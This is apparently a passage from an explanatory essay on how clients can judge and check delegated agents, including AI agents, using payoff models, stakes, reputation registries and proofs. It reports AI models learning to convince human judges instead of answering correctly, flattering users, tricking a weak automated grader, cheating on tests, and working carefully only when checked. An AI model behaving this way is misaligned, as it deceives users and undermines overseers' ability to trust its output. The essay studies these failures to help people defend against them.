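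A software agent that buys on someone's behalf may not test sellers' claims at all. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as better quality. In such a market, a seller gains more from answering quickly than from having the skill it advertises. It doesn't need to lie about that skill, because the buyer isn't comparing sellers' claims.

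### Training that rewards convincing people

An agent can also learn to exploit its evaluators during training. Many language models learn from human approval: people judge the answers, and training makes approved answers more likely. Suppose the judges approve every correct answer and notice a share v of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

1 − v(1 − R),

which is the formula for T when clients miss some failures. Approval rises if R goes up, but it also rises if v goes down.

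For example, with R = 0.70 and v = 0.50, judges approve 85 percent of answers. Raising R to 0.76 increases approval to 88 percent. Lowering v to 0.40 instead, by making wrong answers more persuasive, has the same effect. Training rewards both changes equally, so the model will tend towards whichever is easier to learn.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated the second path in 2024. They trained models on human approval of their answers to difficult reading questions and programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted, which is 1 − v, rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks.

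The models in that study are now old, but the problem has since appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Replacing people with an automated grader doesn't remove the incentive. In OpenAI's work on confessions, a model trained against a weak grader learned to trick it.

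None of these cases shows how large the effect is in current models. Developers now combine approval with other rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests. These are harder to earn by persuasion alone, but they still allow the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Deception and gaps that the agent does not represent

It is unclear whether the models that Wen and colleagues trained were deceiving anyone. The researchers never asked for misleading answers, and they called the result unintended. A method that detects deliberate deception in models built to deceive didn't work on theirs. Mirsky and colleagues likewise distinguish reliability failures from strategic deception, in which an agent exploits what others believe.

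Deliberate deception requires knowing exploitation, in which the agent sees that M exceeds S and acts to keep the difference. An agent that checks recent records and skips old ones may never have estimated M or S. Its owner may have tried several routines and kept the one that brought the fewest complaints. The clients would still over-trust the agent by 0.19.

One way to look for intention is to keep the job the same and change only what the agent believes the client can notice. The Athens passengers did this by saying they didn't know the city, and the drivers' behaviour changed. A migration agent that checks old records only for clients who have announced an audit is also responding to the risk of being caught.

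The opposite result is less informative, because an agent that habitually skips old records will skip them for every client, including those who announce an audit. Such an agent would pass a test for strategic behaviour even though it still loses the records.

Mirsky and colleagues point out that an agent can influence a decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. The migration agent could report that all the recent records match, and the client may wrongly assume that the old ones do too. The agent deceived the client if it chose the sentence because it expected that mistake. An agent that always reports whatever it has checked, with no view of what the client believes, could cause the same mistake without deceiving the client.

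## What those who rely on the agent can do

A client can guard against trusting an agent too much without first working out whether the agent means to deceive it. But different remedies fix different problems. A penalty, for example, can help only if the agent could be trying harder.

### Finding the tasks that hide failure

The detection rate v varies from task to task. To measure it, the client can have an independent checker compare every record in a random sample of finished jobs, then calculate what share of the failures the client had already noticed. In the earlier example, clients notice 90 percent of faults in recent records and 10 percent of those in old ones. Every 100 unchecked jobs leave about 19 unnoticed faults in old records and one in recent ones, so the client should spend nearly all its checking time on the old records.

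The checker may miss failures too. Suppose two checkers review the same jobs separately. The first finds 12 failures, the second finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's failures, so its 10 are probably about half of all failures. That puts the total at about 20, rather than the 16 on the two lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. If some failures are hard for both checkers to see, the true total is higher still.

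### How often to check

In the payoff model, c is the extra cost of doing the job as clients expect, p_H and p_L are the agent's pay before and after exposure, and δ is the weight it gives to income from the next task. Rearranging the condition for honest work gives the exposure probability that the client needs:

d ≥ c(1 − δ)/(δ(p_H − p_L − c)).

With c = 3, p_H = 10, p_L = 4 and δ = 0.95, d, the chance that the client detects skipped work on a given job, must be at least 0.053. An agent that skips the comparison of records fails at 30 percent of its jobs. If the client notices failures only by checking, and a check always finds them, the client has to check about 18 percent of jobs. If a check finds only half of the failures, the client has to check 35 percent. The client should pick the jobs at random after the work is finished, because an agent that knows which jobs will be checked can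 save its effort on the rest.

These rates assume that the client can tell a skipped comparison from bad luck. An agent that compares the records still fails at 10 percent of its tasks. If the client treats every failure it finds as proof of exploitation, honest work protects the agent less, and the client has to check 53 percent of tasks to make honest work worthwhile for the agent. If the client can instead see whether the agent ran the comparison, for example from a log that the agent can't forge, a check always reveals a skipped comparison, and checking 5.3 percent of tasks is enough.

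No checking rate deters the agent once c reaches p_H − p_L, which is 6 here. An honest agent would then keep 10 − 6 = 4 per task, the same as an exposed agent earns, so it has nothing to lose from exposure. In practice checking fails at a lower c, because even a client that inspects the result of every job exposes the agent on only 30 percent of tasks. That deters the agent only if c is at most 5.1.

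### Making exposure expensive

The client can also make exposure more damaging to the agent. If all clients share what they find and nobody hires an exposed agent again, p_L falls from 4 to 0 and the share of tasks the client needs to check falls from 18 to about 8 percent. This fails if the agent can come back under a new name.

A stake is a deposit that the agent loses when a client exposes it. To make honest work pay, the stake F has to satisfy

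F ≥ c/d − δ(p_H − p_L − c)/(1 − δ).

The first term is the loss that would cancel the saving of c per task when the probability of exposure is d. The second is the future income the agent would lose anyway, which is worth 57 here.

| Share of tasks checked | Exposure probability d | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.009 | 276 |
| 5% | 0.015 | 143 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 43 |
| 18% | 0.053 | 0 |

A client that checks 3 percent of tasks therefore needs a stake of nearly 28 times the fee. Stakes also work where no amount of checking alone would. For example, with c = 6 and d = 0.09, a stake of 67 is enough.

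The stake has to earn interest for the agent while the client holds it. Otherwise, locking up 276 costs the agent 13.8 per task at this δ, which is more than the fee. An honest agent also loses an average of 0.83 per task to its mistakes if the client checks 3 percent of tasks and keeps the stake after every failure it finds.

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare the ways software agents can establish trust and consider it a delicate choice what to penalise. Negligence goes unpunished if an agent loses the stake it has put up only for deliberate cheating, but honest agents may stay away if accidents are penalised too. They add that large stakes favour rich agents, and that no stake deters an agent that can gain more from a single job than it would forfeit. They recommend small stakes for minor tasks and larger ones as the possible harm grows.

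### What history to show

Clients who publish an agent's record have to decide how much of it to show. In a record of 1,000 jobs, one more failure lowers the success rate by about 0.001, so an agent with a long record risks little by becoming less careful. In a record that shows only the last 20 jobs, a failure that displaces a success lowers the rate by 0.05. But with so few jobs, luck alone would typically put the displayed rate of an agent with an R of 0.90 off by about 0.07, and a cheat could wait for its bad results to drop off the record. One compromise is to let ordinary failures expire and keep proven cheating on the record permanently.

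*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Counting every job equally allows this. Weighting jobs by value would expose the agent described earlier, which did 95 small jobs well and cheated on five large ones. But those five jobs would then determine almost all of the score, making it about as precise as an unweighted score based on seven jobs.

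The record should also show results separately for each kind of work. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) recommends evaluating networks of agents with a profile on several dimensions instead of a single score. The same approach suits a single agent, such as the migration agent, whose results differed greatly between small and large databases. Hu and Rong add that an agent should go back on probation when its owner or underlying model changes, because the old results may no longer describe it.

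### Lack of skill and lack of will

The table compares six instruments.

| Instrument | If the agent lacks skill | If the agent lacks will | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks | Give the client an accurate T | Deter cheating if exposure costs enough | The checker has to recognise bad work |
| Ratings weighted by value | Reveal failures on large jobs | Stop an agent from building a name on small jobs and cheating on large ones | A few jobs decide the score |
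| Liability | Compensates the client | Makes careless work unprofitable | The client has to prove the failure |
| Stakes | Discourage agents that know their limits | Deter cheating even when checks are rare | They tie up capital and punish bad luck |
| Outside tests | Measure ability directly | Do little, since the agent can try harder on the test | The test may not resemble the job |
| Second opinions | Catch errors that the second expert doesn't share | Catch needless work if the second expert won't be paid to do it | The client pays twice |

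Before relying on penalties, a client should find out whether the agent lacks ability or willingness. It can do this by comparing an outside test of ability with random checks of the agent's ordinary work. Suppose the test measures ability at 0.875 and the checks measure R at 0.70. Willingness is then about 0.80, and a penalty should help. If both figures are 0.70, willingness is about 1, and the client needs a more capable agent. The comparison is misleading if the agent holds back on the test, because the test then underestimates its ability.

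Second opinions are most useful when errors are independent. If 28 percent of dentists recommend a needless filling, as in the Swiss experiment, two dentists who err independently would both recommend one about 8 percent of the time, and would pick the same tooth less often. Language models are a less reliable source of second opinions, because the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested mostly agreed with one another and were mostly wrong.

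A client can also limit the damage an agent can do, which Hu and Rong call constraint. If the migration agent works on a copy and the client keeps the original until it has checked the result, the loss from a failure might fall from 4 to 1. This lowers the minimum T at which delegation is worthwhile from 0.8 to 0.5. The client still over-trusts the agent, but hiring it is no longer a mistake, because R is 0.70, which is above the new minimum. Constraint works whatever the cause of the failures.

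### Evidence on liability

In the laboratory market of Dulleck and colleagues, liability worked far better than verifiability and benefited both consumers and sellers. Consumers' earnings rose from 1.0 to 2.1 per round, more than the 1.6 they could get by staying out, even though the average price rose from 7.1 to 7.8. Sellers' earnings rose from 2.7 to 3.4.

Verification worked better in combination with other rules. When consumers could both verify the treatment and choose among sellers, competition raised efficiency significantly, and sellers whom consumers could recognise seemed to undertreat less. Even when sellers earned the same margin on both treatments, and so had no incentive to cheat, they gave the expensive one to 40 percent of the consumers who needed only the cheap one. Few sellers chose prices with equal margins, so this figure comes from a small part of the data.

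The experimenters enforced liability perfectly, and a real client would have to prove each failure. Suppose the migration agent must pay L for every failure that a client proves. Comparing the records costs 3 and prevents failure in 20 percent of jobs, so if clients can prove a share v of failures, the payment alone makes the comparison worthwhile when

L ≥ 3/(0.20 × v).

If clients can prove every failure, L has to be 15, or 1.5 times the fee. It has to be 50 at v = 0.30 and 500 at v = 0.03. Like stakes, liability therefore depends on detection. It also does little to prevent overcharging, because a customer whose problem is solved has no failure to claim for.

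### Markets of AI agents

Software agents that trade with strangers need an automatic way to apply these instruments. Hu and Rong compared three standards for this in November 2025. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents describe themselves and exchange messages. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, lets them buy things for their users. ERC-8004 provides registries of agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025 (Singh, 2026, *ERC-8004*).

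| | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | "Agent card" listing skills | Approved list of participants | Registration file |
| Reputation | None | Outside the standard, such as records of disputed payments | Public registry of feedback |
| Stakes | None | None | Optional, for validation |
| Proof | None of correct work | Signed record of what the user authorised | Optional, for validation |

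An agent card takes no effort to write, so it is weak evidence of R, and Hu and Rong treat it as a way to find candidates for further vetting. A2A works best inside companies that already know whose agents they are dealing with. AP2's signed record is better evidence, but of what the user authorised. It can show that a user authorised a purchase of up to $200, but not that the agent chose a sensible product.

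ERC-8004 is a standard meant to address the harder problem of trust between strangers. It has been in use on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, though Quicknode (2026) still listed it as a draft in May. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. It reports more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service.

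The ratings were worse, with at least 98.7 percent on each chain showing no evidence of a payment or a task. The registry's own summary is a plain average, with almost no limit on the values a reviewer can enter. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Even with ratings capped at 100, one more top rating would lift the median agent to an average of 90, for 0.3 to 5.5 US cents.

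Xiong and colleagues also looked for people posting reviews from many wallets by tracing which wallets had received their first money from the same source. This flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the chain. Without the flagged reviews, 87 percent of the rated agents on Base would have no reviews. A shared source of money doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets, but the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, so there has been little to steal, and the market doesn't yet show how serious buyers would behave.

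The researchers propose several repairs. One is to replace the average rating with the median, which a single absurd rating can't distort. But a median protects an agent only while fewer than half of its ratings are fake, and 93 percent of all ratings on Base and 96 percent on BNB Smart Chain were flagged. They also suggest weighting each rating by how much the reviewer has paid. An agent could get around this by having its own fake clients pay it, since its owner would lose only the transaction fees. Requiring reviewers to put up a stake that they lose if a rating proves false would be harder to evade, but someone would have to decide which ratings are false.

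The registry makes it easy to sell a reputation as well. Each identity is a transferable token, and clients' feedback stays with the identity, so an inept buyer could acquire a highly rated name, as in Mailath and Samuelson's model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should also record the operator, the model version and the tasks that the agent may perform. Clients could then discount the older ratings if any of these changed.

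### What a cryptographic proof can establish

The third registry in Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification, for independent validation, had no confirmed deployment on the three main networks when Xiong and colleagues finished collecting data. The specification lists several methods the registry could use. Other agents can run the task again and stake money on their verdict. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given program produced a given output without revealing the private data it used. The program can also run inside protected hardware that certifies the code.

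A dispute over a result can be settled without the expense of rerunning the whole computation. In the discussion thread for the *ERC-8004* standard, the builders of a system called AgentChain describe one way to do this. A worker locks up a deposit and submits its result, which anyone may challenge. The two sides then narrow the part of the computation they disagree on to an eighth of its size each round. Eleven rounds reduce four billion steps to one, which is easy to check, and the loser forfeits its deposit. Outsiders have a reason to look for errors because they can earn a reward for exposing a cheat. If a check costs 2 and the reward is 276, checking is profitable as long as more than 0.7 percent of results are false. Below that rate, checkers lose money and will tend to stop, so some cheating should persist.

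All these methods show that a particular program ran, which is mostly evidence about willingness. The migration agent couldn't secretly run a different program, or skip the comparison of records if the program includes it. But if the program misreads a date format, the proof will be just as valid for the damaged records as for good ones. Hu and Rong write that proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment". An agent can also choose to prove only the steps that make it look good.

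A proof is more informative when combined with a test. If an independent tester has measured an R of 0.90 for a program on small databases, a proof that the same program handled the client's small database makes that figure relevant to the client's job. For some tasks, a computer can also specify the result exactly, as in "Every record in the new system equals the one in the old system." A proof of that statement would make the agent's skill irrelevant. This approach doesn't work for legal advice, because nobody can write a similar specification of good advice.

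### Whether checking lowers willingness

Bacharach and colleagues worried that a trustee might infer from incentives how little the other side expects of it, and it might infer the same from checks. In 2006 Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found that people in an experiment did less, on average, for a partner who imposed a minimum than for one who left them free to choose. Later experiments in several countries have given mixed results on whether the lost goodwill outweighs the effort that control enforces. The loss of goodwill disappeared in one variant where the minimum applied to both sides. There are also theoretical reasons to expect less resentment when control protects something the other side already owns or applies to everyone, which favours checking all agents at the same rate. These experiments studied minimum requirements, so they are only indirect evidence about random checks.

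The payoff model shows when the objection matters most. Suppose an agent would give up h = 3.5 per task to avoid letting clients down. This is more than c = 3, so it compares the records even if nobody checks. If a client starts checking 5 percent of tasks and the agent resents this so much that h falls to zero, the agent stops comparing them, because 5 percent is too little to deter it. A few checks can leave the client worse off than none. Checking 18 percent of tasks would make the agent start again, and 6 percent would be enough if h fell only to 2.

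But checking also gives the client a better reason to trust. A client that relies on the 30 percent of failures it notices will put T at 0.91 for an agent with an R of 0.70. If it audits a random 18 of 100 jobs and bases T on those alone, it will get 0.70, give or take 0.10. The same audit helps an agent with an R of 0.90 that clients had put at 0.70. Knowing the truth about someone also doesn't have to make them less willing to honor trust. In the Milan experiment, trustees with a bad record returned more to trustors who knew about it and sent everything anyway.

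However, a good record doesn't justify stopping the checks. The required rate of 18 percent doesn't depend on how many checks the agent has already passed, and the agent may have worked carefully only because it was being checked.
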